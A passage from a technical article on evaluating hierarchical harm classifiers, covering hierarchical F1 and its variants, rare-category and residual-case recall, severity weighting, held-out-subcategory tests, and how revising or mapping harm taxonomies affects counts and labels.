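0.35 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.55

The best threshold in this example is below 0.35. In their second example, two subcategories have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, and adding the less likely one lowers the expected score from 0.725 to 0.720, so the best threshold is above 0.35. Because no single threshold is best for both requests, Plaud and colleagues compare models across all thresholds.

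An operator shouldn't choose thresholds only to maximise this score. In the first example, the phishing label that improves the score has a 65% chance of being wrong. Adding it would still give the higher score, 0.58 rather than 0.57, if half the probability of the other two kinds of fraud belonged to residual cases instead. Thresholds tuned this way would put phishing labels on many fake invoices.

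### What lowest-common-ancestor measures correct

Hierarchical F1 depends on the depth of the taxonomy. Confusing two siblings at the second level leaves one of two labels correct, for a score of 0.50. The same mistake at the end of a six-level path, such as the one for muscle spasm of the back, leaves five of six labels correct, for a score of 0.83. An operator could therefore raise its score without improving the classifier by inserting extra levels between fraud and phishing.

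Kosmopoulos and colleagues address this in *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* with measures based on the lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that contains both the true and the predicted label. The calculation adds only the categories on the path from each label up to that ancestor, so both confusions between siblings score 0.50.

These measures also handle labels with multiple parents better. If a classifier labels a phishing request as identity theft, ordinary hierarchical scoring adds both of identity theft's parents, "fraud" and "privacy", to the prediction, which gives an F1 of 0.40. The new measure uses only the shorter path through fraud and gives 0.50, the same score as if the classifier had predicted investment fraud.

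The measures also reflect distance better when an item has several labels. Kosmopoulos and colleagues consider an item that receives its correct label and one wrong one. Hierarchical F1 is 0.89 whether the wrong label is a sibling of the correct label or a sibling of that label's parent. The new measure is 0.80 in the first case and 0.66 in the second, where the wrong label is more distant.

Ignoring depth can be a drawback for misuse screening. If the root counts as a category, labelling a general fraud request "drugs" also scores 0.50, because the two are siblings at the top level. The measure doesn't reveal violations either. It drops any label that has a descendant in the same set, to avoid rewarding systems for listing extra ancestors, so "phishing" scores 1 with or without "fraud".

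### Counting codes within a family

Adding ancestors to a set also hides how many codes fall under each ancestor. In an example from Falis and colleagues, a patient has three correct codes in ICD-9's family 364, and a system assigns four codes in that family, only one of which is right. Both sets contain the parent code 364, so ordinary hierarchical scoring counts one true positive and no errors at the family level.

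Their alternative, count-preserving hierarchical evaluation (CoPHE), compares the number of predicted codes in a family, *x*, with the number of true ones, *y*:

true positives = min(*x*, *y*)

false positives = max(*x* − *y*, 0)

misses = max(*y* − *x*, 0)

With *x* = 4 and *y* = 3, the family has three true positives and one false positive, so its precision is 75%. CoPHE can detect that a system assigns too many or too few codes in a family, but the family score doesn't show whether the codes are correct.

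Falis and colleagues tested three coding models. CoPHE scores were 2 to 3 points higher than ordinary F1 scores, and set-based hierarchical scores were another 1 to 2 points higher. The models ranked in the same order on all three measures. In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans* (2022), Kim, Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern for a later model, which scored 58.8 on ordinary micro F1, 62.9 on CoPHE and 64.3 on the set-based measure. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the measure. Falis and colleagues recommend presenting hierarchical scores as well as ordinary ones.

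In harm classification, counting is most useful when one conversation involves several schemes. If a user asks for a phishing e-mail, a fake investment fund and a stolen identity, a system that finds only the first gets full credit for "fraud" under ordinary hierarchical scoring. CoPHE would record two misses. But it counts only the labels that annotators assign at the most specific level, so a fake invoice would count only if it had a leaf label such as "other specified fraud".

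### Scoring rare categories separately

In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) divided ICD-10-CM codes into three bands by how often they occur in the training data: rare (up to 100 occurrences), uncommon (101 to 1,000) and common (more than 1,000). They selected 150 hospital discharge summaries, 50 per band, placing each summary in the band of its rarest code. Then they calculated micro F1 for each band. A missed code counts against its own band, and a false positive counts against the band of the wrongly assigned code.

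They also tested 153 summaries that involved injuries, where the rules often require extra codes for what caused the injury and where it happened. The table compares a classifier trained on hospital records (PLM-ICD), a language model that follows a fixed sequence of steps (CodeSeeker), and the same language model when it chooses its own searches of the official code books.

| System | All codes: rare | All codes: uncommon | All codes: common | Injury codes: rare | Injury codes: uncommon | Injury codes: common |
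|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search tools | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |

PLM-ICD was best on common codes and worst on rare ones. A random sample of summaries contains mostly common codes, so an ordinary average would make PLM-ICD look strong. CodeSeeker was far better on rare codes but almost useless on injury codes, whether rare or common. Yock and colleagues attribute this to its fixed sequence, which couldn't find the additional codes that the rules require. Grouping the results by rarity alone would have hidden this failure.

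The samples are small and come from one hospital, but these gaps are large. Harm classifiers need the same kind of breakdown. Residual cases should have their own band, because counting a fake invoice under the common label "fraud" would hide how little training data there is for fake invoices.

### Near misses can be serious

Most hierarchical measures assume that a mistake is milder when the two categories are closer in the taxonomy. Some researchers call this distance "mistake severity". *Hier-COS* (2025), a paper on hierarchical image classification, notes that the usual severity score averages distance over misclassified items only. Suppose one model makes 10 mistakes at distance 2, and another makes the same 10 plus 30 at distance 1. The second model is worse, but its average severity is 1.25, compared with 2 for the first.

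The assumption often holds for fraud. If phishing and investment fraud go to the same reviewers, confusing them mainly distorts the counts. The assumption fails when sibling labels differ in seriousness. ICD-9 lists malignant and benign hypertension as siblings, although the malignant form is much more dangerous. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on content moderation, divides self-harm into two levels of severity. It matches an outside benchmark's requests for information to the lower level and its requests for instructions to the higher one. Confusing those levels would give a hierarchical F1 of 0.50, the same as confusing two kinds of fraud.

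One response is to keep severity out of the tree. *Shieldstral* (2026) uses a test taxonomy whose categories differ by type of harm, not severity. *HaloGuard 1.0* assigns each harmful policy to a risk tier, with fraud in the "moderate" tier and child sexual abuse material in the "critical" one. Those tiers determine the composition of the training data, but an operator could also use them to weight errors.

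#### Weights can change the winner

Lanus and colleagues put the weights on the links of the tree. A prediction gains the weight of each link its path shares with the true path and loses the weight of each link that appears in only one of them. The same confusion can therefore be penalized more heavily in one application than in another. Mistaking a house cat for a dog may be worse than mistaking it for a jaguar in a DNA-related task, but the reverse is true for a wildlife camera used in animal control.

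They compared a cautious model, which tended to choose a label too close to the root, with an aggressive one, which tended to choose a label too close to the leaves. Both had an ordinary F1 of 0.18. A weighted score similar to recall gave these results:

| Position of most of the weight | Cautious model | Aggressive model |
|---|---|---|
| Near the root | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Spread fairly evenly | 0.84 | 0.83 |
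| Near the leaves | 0.89 | 0.74 |

A developer can thus change which model scores higher by shifting the weights. On a related score similar to precision, putting the weight near the leaves gave the model that was always wrong 0.77 and the cautious one only 0.62. Developers should therefore set the weights before testing and justify them by the consequences of each error. Hi-Guard's reward does the opposite of most hierarchical measures and gives the largest penalties for confusing siblings at the deepest level.

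*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of how AI systems handle spoken requests, weights errors without using a tree. Errors involving life safety have a weight of 10, financial loss or fraud 5, a duty to a vulnerable customer 4, privacy or compliance 2, and ordinary service 1. The paper reports unweighted error rates as its main results and weighted risk in a separate column. This is sensible because weights can hide differences too. Ten missed frauds have the same total weight, 50, as four missed frauds and three missed threats to life.

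OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades harmful model responses on four levels, from negligible to high, according to the severity and likelihood of the harm. It reports these grades as well as how often the model fails. The grading model isn't given the content policy. An operator could grade missed requests the same way, including residual cases, because the grade doesn't require a matching category.

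### Figures to report

Three invented systems are tested on the hundred fraud requests and a set of harmless ones that none of them flags. As before, fraud is the only parent label. System A labels all 80 listed cases correctly but misses the 20 residual ones. System B flags all 100 as fraud but mislabels ten phishing requests as investment fraud. System C matches A, except that it omits the fraud label on 20 listed cases.

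| Figure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical F1, micro | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Hierarchical F1, averaged per fraud request | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Fraud recall | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Fraud precision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subcategory recall | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Subcategory precision | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Recall on residual cases | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Violations, as a share of requests with a child label | 0% | 0% | 25% |

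The micro score doesn't distinguish the systems, partly because a residual case has one true label and a listed case has two, so the residual case counts half as much. Averaging per request shows that B is better but still doesn't distinguish A from C. The per-request average also becomes almost meaningless on ordinary traffic if every harmless request without a flag counts as a perfect score.

A report on a harm classifier should therefore give recall and precision at each level, recall on residual cases and the violation rate, measured at the thresholds the operator uses. It should list recall and precision separately for each broad category, since a good result for drugs can't make up for a poor one for fraud. An average such as hierarchical F1 can accompany these figures but shouldn't replace them. Missing labels in the test set can distort any of these measures, so the report should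 also explain how annotators found and checked the residual cases.

The number of residual cases also affects how precisely recall can be measured. If a system catches 14 of 20, its measured recall is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If it catches 140 of 200, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%.

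## What tests at each level show about harm classifiers

Opir, a classifier family from Stepanov and Smechov, has 996 labels across three levels, so an operator might use it to compare broad and narrow labels. The model scores each label independently and assigns those that reach a threshold, 0.5 by default. The largest version had an average macro F1 of 0.80 on 12 yes-or-no safety tests, just behind an Nvidia classifier at 0.81. On 17 tests of narrower categories, the largest Opir version had an average accuracy of 0.54.

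The difference between 0.80 and 0.54 doesn't measure how much harder narrow labels are. Macro F1 and accuracy count errors differently, and the two groups of tests use partly different data. A guess is also more likely to be right when there are two possible answers than when there are a dozen. Some collections of prompts appear in both groups, but even there the measures differ:

| Source of the prompts | Safe or unsafe, macro F1 | Category, accuracy |
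|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Aegis | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Stepanov and Smechov trained Opir on some of the training data from the collections behind the two highest scores in the middle column, so those scores may overstate how well it handles unfamiliar data.

All the category tests use the outside datasets' categories. Stepanov and Smechov don't report results for the 16, 126 and 854 labels at Opir's own three levels, or how often it assigns a child label without its parent. An accuracy of 0.48 could therefore come from a model that usually finds the right broad harm but picks the wrong subcategory, or from one that gets both wrong. Stepanov and Smechov also explain that Opir did poorly on OR-Bench, which includes many harmless prompts that look harmful, partly because it placed those prompts in its own broader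 categories for sensitive but harmless text, which the test counted as errors.

### Letting categories change the verdict

Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between levels more directly in *GLiGuard*. Their small classifier gives a safe-or-unsafe verdict and also checks for 14 kinds of harm. They compared the verdict alone with a rule that changes "safe" to "unsafe" whenever the model assigns a harm category, which is a version of raising the parent to match the child.

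| Prompts | F1, verdict alone | F1, categories can override |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 93.4 | 97.7 |
| HarmBench | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| WildGuard | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| OpenAI moderation | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| Average | 87.0 | 87.7 |

The rule can only add "unsafe" verdicts, so any drop in F1 must come from false alarms. It helped most on the two collections with mostly clearly harmful prompts, where few false alarms are possible, and hurt most on OpenAI's, which has more borderline prompts. The average F1 on model responses didn't change. Almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, so an operator should measure the extra false alarms there before adopting the rule because of a 0.7-point gain.

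### One dataset scored at three levels

An older contest allows a cleaner comparison between levels, because it used the same posts and the same measure throughout. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, collected 20,000 comments from the social networks Reddit and Gab. Competing systems first decided whether a comment was sexist. They then sorted the sexist comments into four categories, such as threats and derogation, and finally into 11 narrower types. A team called stce came close to the best result at every level:

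| Level | Classes | Macro F1, random guessing | Macro F1, stce | Macro F1, best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 2 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Category | 4 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Narrower type | 11 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Random guessing scores lower as the number of classes grows, but that explains only part of the decline. The team's score was 77% of the way from random guessing to a perfect score at the first level, 63% at the second and 52% at the third. Scarce data probably also contributed. The rarest of the 11 types had 47 training comments and 14 test comments, yet it counts as much in the macro average as a type with 205 test comments.

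The lower two scores also overstate how well a deployed cascade would perform. Kirk and colleagues gave the systems only sexist comments at those levels, so sexist comments that the first stage would have missed don't lower the second and third scores.

The most useful result for completeness is a breakdown of errors at the top level. The ten best systems all missed the same 100 sexist comments. Kirk and colleagues give the share of these misses in each category, which can be compared with the number of test comments:

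| Category | Sexist test comments | Missed by all ten systems | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation | 454 | 34 | 7% |
| Threats | 89 | 9 | 10% |
| Animosity | 333 | 41 | 12% |
| Prejudiced discussion | 94 | 16 | 17% |

The broad label misses more cases of animosity, which includes backhanded compliments and stereotypes, than of any other category. But its miss rate is highest for prejudiced discussion, such as denying that discrimination exists. The developer of a misuse classifier could produce the same table for fraud by counting how many fraud requests of each kind fail to get the fraud label.

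Some of these misses may come from wrong labels. Kirk and colleagues reread 100 of the comments that all ten systems had misjudged, which included false positives as well as misses, and attributed 24 to annotation errors. The table has no row for residual cases because the designers intended the 11 types to cover all sexist content.

### Large gaps between kinds of harm

The variation can be much greater when a test covers more kinds of harm. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived more than 400 risk categories from the published rules of companies, regulators and professional bodies. Language models wrote examples that break each rule and harmless examples on the same topics. Kang and colleagues then ran 19 safety classifiers on these examples. The scores for each category measure only the broadest verdict, which is whether a classifier flagged the harmful examples at all.

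On the examples based on Instagram's rules, the classifiers' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. On the finance examples, which include fraud and money laundering, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety had an F1 of 0. Its four categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so the score probably reflects a gap in its taxonomy more than poor detection. The best classifier in the comparison, IBM's Granite Guardian 3B, reached 0.904 on the same examples.

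Kang and colleagues also compared four versions of Llama Guard across 23 Instagram categories. Average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth, a decline that the average doesn't show.

#### Why precision exceeded recall

On the social media examples, average precision was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479. Kang and colleagues describe this as a conservative bias: the classifiers miss more harms in exchange for fewer false alarms.

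The recall figure is worrying because the classifiers missed more than half of the harmful examples on average. The comparison with precision is less informative, because precision exceeds recall whenever a classifier flags fewer items than are harmful. These averages imply about 68 flags for every 100 harmful examples. Half of the test examples were harmful, which kept the number of possible false alarms low.

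In the earlier example of ordinary traffic, with 100 harmful requests and about 1,000 false alarms, the same recall would mean a precision of about 5%. The classifiers would then look too quick to flag requests instead of conservative, although they would still miss half of the harmful ones.

### Which negatives to count

A category's score also depends on which requests the test treats as negatives. Meta's 2023 paper on the first version of its classifier, *Llama Guard*, describes two ways to choose them. "One versus all" counts everything outside the category as a negative, including other harms. "One versus benign" counts only harmless requests as negatives and leaves other harms out of the test.

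Suppose a phishing detector flags 36 of 40 phishing requests, 12 of the 60 other fraud requests and 4 of 1,000 harmless ones. The two methods give different results for the same detector:

| Method | Negatives | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One versus benign | 1,000 harmless | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| One versus all | 1,000 harmless, 60 other fraud | 90% | 69% | 0.78 |

Meta's researchers warn that the easier method can inflate scores because it may remove the negative examples that most resemble the category. They used the harder method for Llama Guard and the easier one for other companies' tools, whose fixed categories didn't match the test's. Llama Guard still scored far higher on Meta's own test set, though it had the advantage of being trained on the same definitions.

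One-versus-all testing is better for a child label such as phishing, because the easier method would miss the error when the detector labels a fake invoice as phishing. A test of the parent label, fraud, should count that invoice as a positive. Its negatives should be harmless requests and harmful requests outside fraud, such as those about drugs.

Llama Guard's results for a residual category are also encouraging. Its original taxonomy had six categories, and annotators could use "criminal planning" only for crimes that fitted none of the others. On prompts, the model's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.927 for this category, the second highest of the six. The category's size may explain some of that success. It held 3,915 of the 13,997 annotated prompts, and this measure favours common categories because even random scores produce an area roughly equal to the share of positives.

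### Testing with a different taxonomy

A model can do well on a category because it has memorised what that label meant in its training data. *Shieldstral*, a classifier with 3 billion parameters, was checked for this using one taxonomy designed for training and another designed for testing. Shieldstral reads a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text contains hate speech, and returns a score, so it can answer questions about categories it was never trained on.

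The training taxonomy has 11 broad categories and 73 leaves, and the test taxonomy has 12 broad categories, 26 subcategories and 52 leaves. No leaf in one corresponds exactly to a leaf in the other. For example, the training taxonomy puts drugs, fraud and hacking in one crime category, while the test taxonomy divides crime into property crime, cybercrime and drug crimes. The developers also used different language models and starting texts to write the test examples. The negative examples are harmful texts from a sibling category, so a model can't succeed just by recognising that a text is unsafe.

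Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3% on this test, compared with 94.1% for OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-safeguard. On a separate validation set, the developers measured what their generated training data had added:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Merged from several models | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

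A model that always answered "no" was right on 37.8% of this set, so about 62% of the correct answers were "yes". Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 77%, which makes the second model's F1 of 84.4% less impressive. The model trained only on public data scored below 77%. The merged model's high precision is better evidence that it distinguishes between similar harms.

The results by level also show why a parent needs its own test. Shieldstral's F1 was 93.8% for consumer fraud and 90.6% for corporate crime, but 87.3% for their parent, financial crime. The parent can score lower than both because it has its own question and test examples. An average of the leaf scores also would not show how well the model detects fraud in the sense used in the running example, because the test taxonomy puts phishing under cybercrime and identity theft under privacy violations, not under financial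 crime.

Changing the taxonomy tests whether a classifier can follow unfamiliar definitions, but not whether it recognises an unfamiliar harm, because both taxonomies cover fraud and the training data contained examples of it.

### The held-out-subcategory test

An operator can imitate an unfamiliar harm by hiding a familiar one from the model. For phishing, the test works as follows:

1. Remove every phishing request from the training data, including those that also have another label.
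2. Keep the fraud label on all the other fraud requests, including the residual ones.
3. Train a new model in the same way as the original, and set its fraud threshold without using any phishing requests.
4. Give the new model phishing requests and measure how many it flags as fraud.
5. Put phishing back, remove investment fraud and repeat the process, then do the same for identity theft.

The test requires removing phishing requests from the training data, so that the model's fraud score depends on what it learned from other schemes. If only the phishing label were deleted, the model would still learn from phishing requests labelled "fraud".

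Here are invented results for the 80 listed requests in the fraud example:

| Child | Test requests | Flagged as fraud, child in training | Flagged as fraud, child removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 40 | 38 (95%) | 28 (70%) |
| Investment fraud | 30 | 27 (90%) | 18 (60%) |
| Identity theft | 10 | 9 (90%) | 3 (30%) |
| Total | 80 | 74 (93%) | 49 (61%) |

The ordinary test in the third column suggests that the fraud category is nearly complete. The last column suggests that the classifier would miss about four in ten requests involving a type of fraud absent from its training data, and many more if that type resembled the others as little as identity theft does. The operator also needs to measure false alarms for each new model, because a model that flagged everything would have perfect recall.

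The estimate assumes that future schemes will differ from the listed ones about as much as the listed ones differ from each other. Real new schemes could be easier to detect, if most are small variations on known frauds, or harder, if users design them to avoid detection. Recall on verified residual cases is therefore a useful second measurement, provided those cases weren't in the training data.

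Two published tests have come close to this design, but neither measures how well a parent label covers a child category whose name and examples are both missing. Hi-Guard's new classes were missing from its training data, but its instructions presumably included them. ProGuard's training data still included the categories that were removed from its prompt.

#### Related examples that spoil the test

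The test is too easy if examples of the removed child category remain in the training data in another form. An annotator may have filed a phishing e-mail under investment fraud, or a dataset may contain a translation or light rewording of a test request. Developers who generate 27 versions of each subcategory, as HaloGuard's did, need to remove all 27. Developers can reduce this overlap by grouping requests by scheme or source and keeping each group entirely in training or entirely in testing. Using different language models and starting texts for the test, as Shieldstral's developers did, also reduces the chance that the classifier recognises a writing style.

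Harmless examples left in the training data can make the test too hard. If the operator removes requests to write phishing e-mails but keeps their harmless counterparts, such as questions about how to spot a phishing e-mail, the model will learn that talk of fake login pages is always harmless. Recall will then be lower than for a new scheme, for which the model would have neither harmful nor harmless examples. The operator should remove the counterparts from the training data too, but keep enough of them in the test to measure false alarms.

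Retraining can't erase what a language model learned before its safety training. Almost any such model learned about phishing in that earlier training, so the test shows only whether the safety training carries over to phishing. Starting from a model already trained as a safety classifier weakens the test further.

When a general-purpose model reads the taxonomy in a prompt, the operator can test completeness by deleting the name, definition and examples of phishing while keeping a broad definition of fraud. The operator should check how the model was trained before interpreting the result. To teach Llama Guard to consider only the listed categories, Meta's researchers sometimes deleted every category that an example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". If the prompt lists only investment fraud and identity theft, such a model is following its training when it labels phishing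 "safe". The prompt has to include fraud itself for the test to measure completeness.

#### How many requests and how many children

Small subcategories give imprecise results, as the 20 residual cases did earlier. The classifier caught 3 of 10 identity theft requests, which gives a 95% interval for recall of about 11% to 60%. Even for phishing, where it caught 28 of 40, the interval runs from 55% to 82%. Estimating a recall near 70% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 requests per subcategory, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 320. Twenty-seven rewordings of one scheme give much less information than 27 separate schemes.

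Testing more requests doesn't make up for having few child categories. The three recall figures in the example, 70%, 60% and 30%, average 53%. If an operator treats them as a sample of all the kinds of fraud that might appear, the 95% interval for the mean covers nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. The lowest figure is more informative than the mean, because it shows that the broad label could miss most requests involving at least one plausible kind of fraud.

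Each removed child requires another training run, which is manageable for three subcategories but not for HaloGuard's 2,416. A developer with a large taxonomy could test a random selection or remove several children at once. Removing a whole group of similar children, such as every scheme that uses fake login pages, is a harder test than removing one, because it also removes the closest examples the parent could generalise from.

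## Revising and mapping taxonomies without losing coverage

Withholding the phishing category from a classifier shows how it handles a kind of fraud that the taxonomy doesn't name. When an operator later adds a new kind of fraud to the taxonomy, some labels that annotators have already assigned change meaning.

Suppose that in a later month the operator again sees a hundred fraud requests, 20 of them labelled "other fraud". Eight of the 20 ask for help with romance scams, in which someone pretends to love the victim to get money. The operator makes romance scams a fourth named subcategory and keeps "other fraud" for the remaining 12.

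### Which old labels survive a split

| Old label | What stays valid | What needs review |
|---|---|---|
| Other fraud | "Yes" for fraud, "no" for the three older subcategories | Whether it is a romance scam or still residual |
| Investment fraud | "Yes" for fraud and investment fraud | Whether it is also a romance scam |
| Fraud, too vague to place | "Yes" for fraud | Nothing, but romance scams is one more unknown |
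| Not fraud | "No" for fraud and, in principle, for every subcategory | A sample, in case annotators missed romance scams |

Requests labeled as investment fraud need review because some scammers court a victim before recommending a fake fund. Until someone has checked those requests, the developer should mask the romance label rather than mark it "no".

The last row matters most for completeness. A request for affectionate messages to a stranger can look harmless to an annotator who has no definition of romance scams. Any such requests found in the sample should have been labeled as fraud from the start.

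The operator can keep the fraud threshold only if the fraud scores stay the same. In a model like C-HMCNN, where the fraud score is the highest score in its branch, a new output for romance scams can raise the fraud score of some requests, which adds both correct flags and false alarms. Retraining can shift every score, so the operator has to set all the thresholds again. Eight examples are too few to set a reliable threshold for romance scams, so requests flagged as romance scams could go to reviewers at first.

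### How a broad count changes when the world doesn't

If a monthly report calculates fraud by adding up the four old codes, it now finds 40 + 30 + 10 + 12 = 92 requests. Fraud seems to have fallen by 8%, but the report has only left out the new code. Other revisions distort the total in other ways:

| Revision | Old labels | Fraud count |
|---|---|---|
| Split romance scams from "other fraud" | Someone must review the 20 | 100, or 92 if the report omits the new code |
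| Merge phishing and identity theft | A program can convert them | 100, or 50 if the report still looks for the old codes |
| Move identity theft to privacy alone | The label stays but loses its fraud parent | 90 |
| Add ticket scams, which annotators had marked harmless | Someone must search the harmless requests | 105, if there are five |

Counting the fraud label directly prevents the errors in the first two rows. The last two rows involve real changes of definition, so the operator should label one month's requests under both versions. If the old version gives 100 fraud requests and the new one gives 90, multiplying earlier totals by 0.9 makes them roughly comparable to new ones, as long as identity theft's share of fraud was stable.

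The ICD has the same problem. Three codes replaced I49.8, the residual code for cardiac arrhythmias. Each of them maps back to I49.8, but an old I49.8 record has no single match among the three. Converting all the old records to I49.89, the new residual code, would make it look as if Brugada syndrome first occurred in October 2026.

American hospitals faced this on a larger scale when they moved from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM in 2015. The federal government published conversion files called the General Equivalence Mappings, with a separate file for each direction. Flags mark approximate matches and codes with no match.

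### What product catalogues do

Online shops revise their categories far more often. Shopify's *product taxonomy* has a changelog and versions named by date, such as 2024-07, and gets at most one stable release per quarter. The February 2026 revision added 722 codes, moved 84, retired 24 and renamed two, according to *Shopify Product Tax Code Updates* (2026), a notice from the tax software company Zamp.

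The category for popcorn kernels moved from kitchen appliance accessories to food but kept its ID. A shop that sold the same amount of popcorn as before would report lower kitchen sales and higher food sales. The move can also change the tax, because some states exempt food but not kitchen accessories. Moving a harm category can likewise change how a request is handled, for example if the category moves from privacy violations to fraud and the operator blocks privacy violations but only reviews fraud.

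Retired codes are riskier. Of the 24 retired codes, 22 covered clothing, accessories or shoes for babies and toddlers, and the new codes include a wider category for babies and children. Zamp warns that a product with a retired code has no recognised tax classification until the seller assigns another. Similarly, if an operator deleted the code for phishing in a harm taxonomy, a program looking up the parent of an old phishing label would find nothing, and the request would no longer be counted as fraud.

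Google accepts categories from any version of its product taxonomy published since August 2011 and converts them to the latest version. It warns sellers that the category they see later may therefore differ from the one they submitted. Its help page also shows why IDs are safer than names, since the path for category 2271 (dresses) includes "Clothing" in one example and "Apparel" in another.

IDs are useful only while someone keeps the list that explains them. On Shopify's forum, a developer called binarydata22 reported that a program relied on numeric IDs from a text file that Shopify had taken offline. The operator of a harm classifier should store the taxonomy version with every label and keep every old list and mapping file.

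The smaller "other fraud" also needs a new ID, even though its name is the same, because it no longer includes romance scams. In the ICD, the remaining arrhythmias likewise got a new code, I49.89, instead of keeping I49.8.

### Finding categories to add

Shopify uses AI agents to improve a taxonomy of more than 10,000 categories as new products appear, Raghavan and Tejedor write on its engineering blog. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) partly automated the search for missing harm categories. They started with 20 categories and a separate collection of 578 harmful concepts. They used CLIP to measure how similar the concepts were to the categories, and grouped the concepts into 30 clusters. They added the eight clusters farthest from the existing categories as new categories, including discrimination and extremist ideologies.

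This method can find only harms in the concept collection, and it adds eight categories regardless of how many the taxonomy lacks. One of the eight, "substance abuse", also overlaps with the existing "drug use". A table that assigns each concept to one or more categories is more useful for later revisions. If an operator stores the concept "fake invoices" with each request it labels "other fraud", it can move all those requests to another category by changing one row.

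Requests that look harmful but fit no category may also reveal gaps in a taxonomy. *LionGuard 2* has a separate safe-or-unsafe output, which flagged about 4% of 43,075 test items as unsafe even though every category score was below its threshold. Its developers treat these cases as inconsistencies to reduce. Some may be false alarms, but others could be harms that the categories leave out.

### Relabelling old data or labelling new data

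After splitting a category, an operator can spend its annotation budget on relabeling old requests or labeling new ones. Lin, Pathak and colleagues compared the two options using images in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (2022). In one test, a model first learned to sort 50,000 photographs of living things into 123 biological orders and then had to learn 810 species. Annotators could either add species labels to the same photographs or label 50,000 new ones.

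The table gives average accuracy per class for the first two collections and the average overlap between predicted and true areas for the street scenes. All scores are out of 100.

| Images and classes | Relabel old | Label new | Label new, also use old broad labels | New labels on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 20 to 100 | 65.3 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| Living things, 123 to 810 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 84.3 | 84.5 |
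| Street scenes, 66 to 116 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 31.4 | 31.7 |

Training on new images alone worked only slightly better than training on relabelled old ones. Adding the old images to the new ones helped more, because their broad labels were still correct. Continuing to train the earlier model also helped. On images of living things, starting again from random weights reduced accuracy from 73.6% to 65.7%.

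Lin and colleagues used an old label by adding up the scores of all the new classes it covers. Suppose the new model gives an old "other fraud" request 0.5 for romance scams, 0.2 for the smaller residual category and 0.3 for phishing. The old label covers the first two, so its score and loss are

0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7

−ln 0.7 = 0.36

Training raises the combined score but doesn't determine which of the two labels is right. The researchers also used a model to predict the new labels of old images, then used the old labels to correct the predictions. In this example, the correction sets the phishing score to 0 and rescales the other two to 0.71 and 0.29.

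The calculation works only if the new taxonomy keeps a residual class. Without one, romance scams would be the only new class under the old label, and the model would be trained to label every old request for a fake invoice as a romance scam. The street-scene dataset, Mapillary, avoids this. Its catch-all class "void" became named classes such as "traffic island" and "temporary barrier", along with a narrower residual class, "void-ground".

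Mapillary also merged some classes, and there the summing method did no better than training separate outputs for the old and new labels.

A method can score higher than the last column of the table, which Lin and colleagues call an upper bound. In a test with four successive taxonomies, their best method reached 85.3%, while the model with all the newest labels reached 84.6% because it didn't use the broad labels. The scores also measure the newest classes, so they don't show whether the broad classes stayed complete.

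Lin and colleagues conclude that one should always label new data. This is good advice for training, especially when harms change, but it assumes that relabelling old data costs as much as labelling new data. An annotator with free-text notes can sort 20 old "other fraud" requests in minutes, and relabelling is the only way to find out how common romance scams were before the split. An operator can spend most of its budget on new requests and still relabel its test set and a sample from each earlier month.

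*CLEO* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, criticizes Lin and colleagues for storing and reusing all the old data. Without that data, a model can suffer catastrophic forgetting, losing earlier skills as it learns new ones. An operator that deletes user requests after a few weeks runs this risk. Training its classifier only on recent romance scams could weaken phishing detection, even though the definition of phishing hasn't changed.

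### Joining taxonomies from different providers

To compare moderation tools, *LionGuard 2* translates their categories, and those of several benchmarks, into six harms: hateful content, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and misconduct. These rows from its mapping include some from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 45 categories of unsafe request:

| Source | Original category | Category in *LionGuard 2* |
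|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | Violence | Violence or illegal misconduct |
| OpenAI | Illicit/violent | Violence and illegal misconduct |
| Llama Guard 3 | Non-violent crimes | Illegal misconduct |
| Llama Guard 3 | Privacy | None |
| SORRY-Bench | Fraud, scams and deception | Illegal misconduct |
| SORRY-Bench | Impersonation | Socially unacceptable misconduct |
| SORRY-Bench | False advertising | None |

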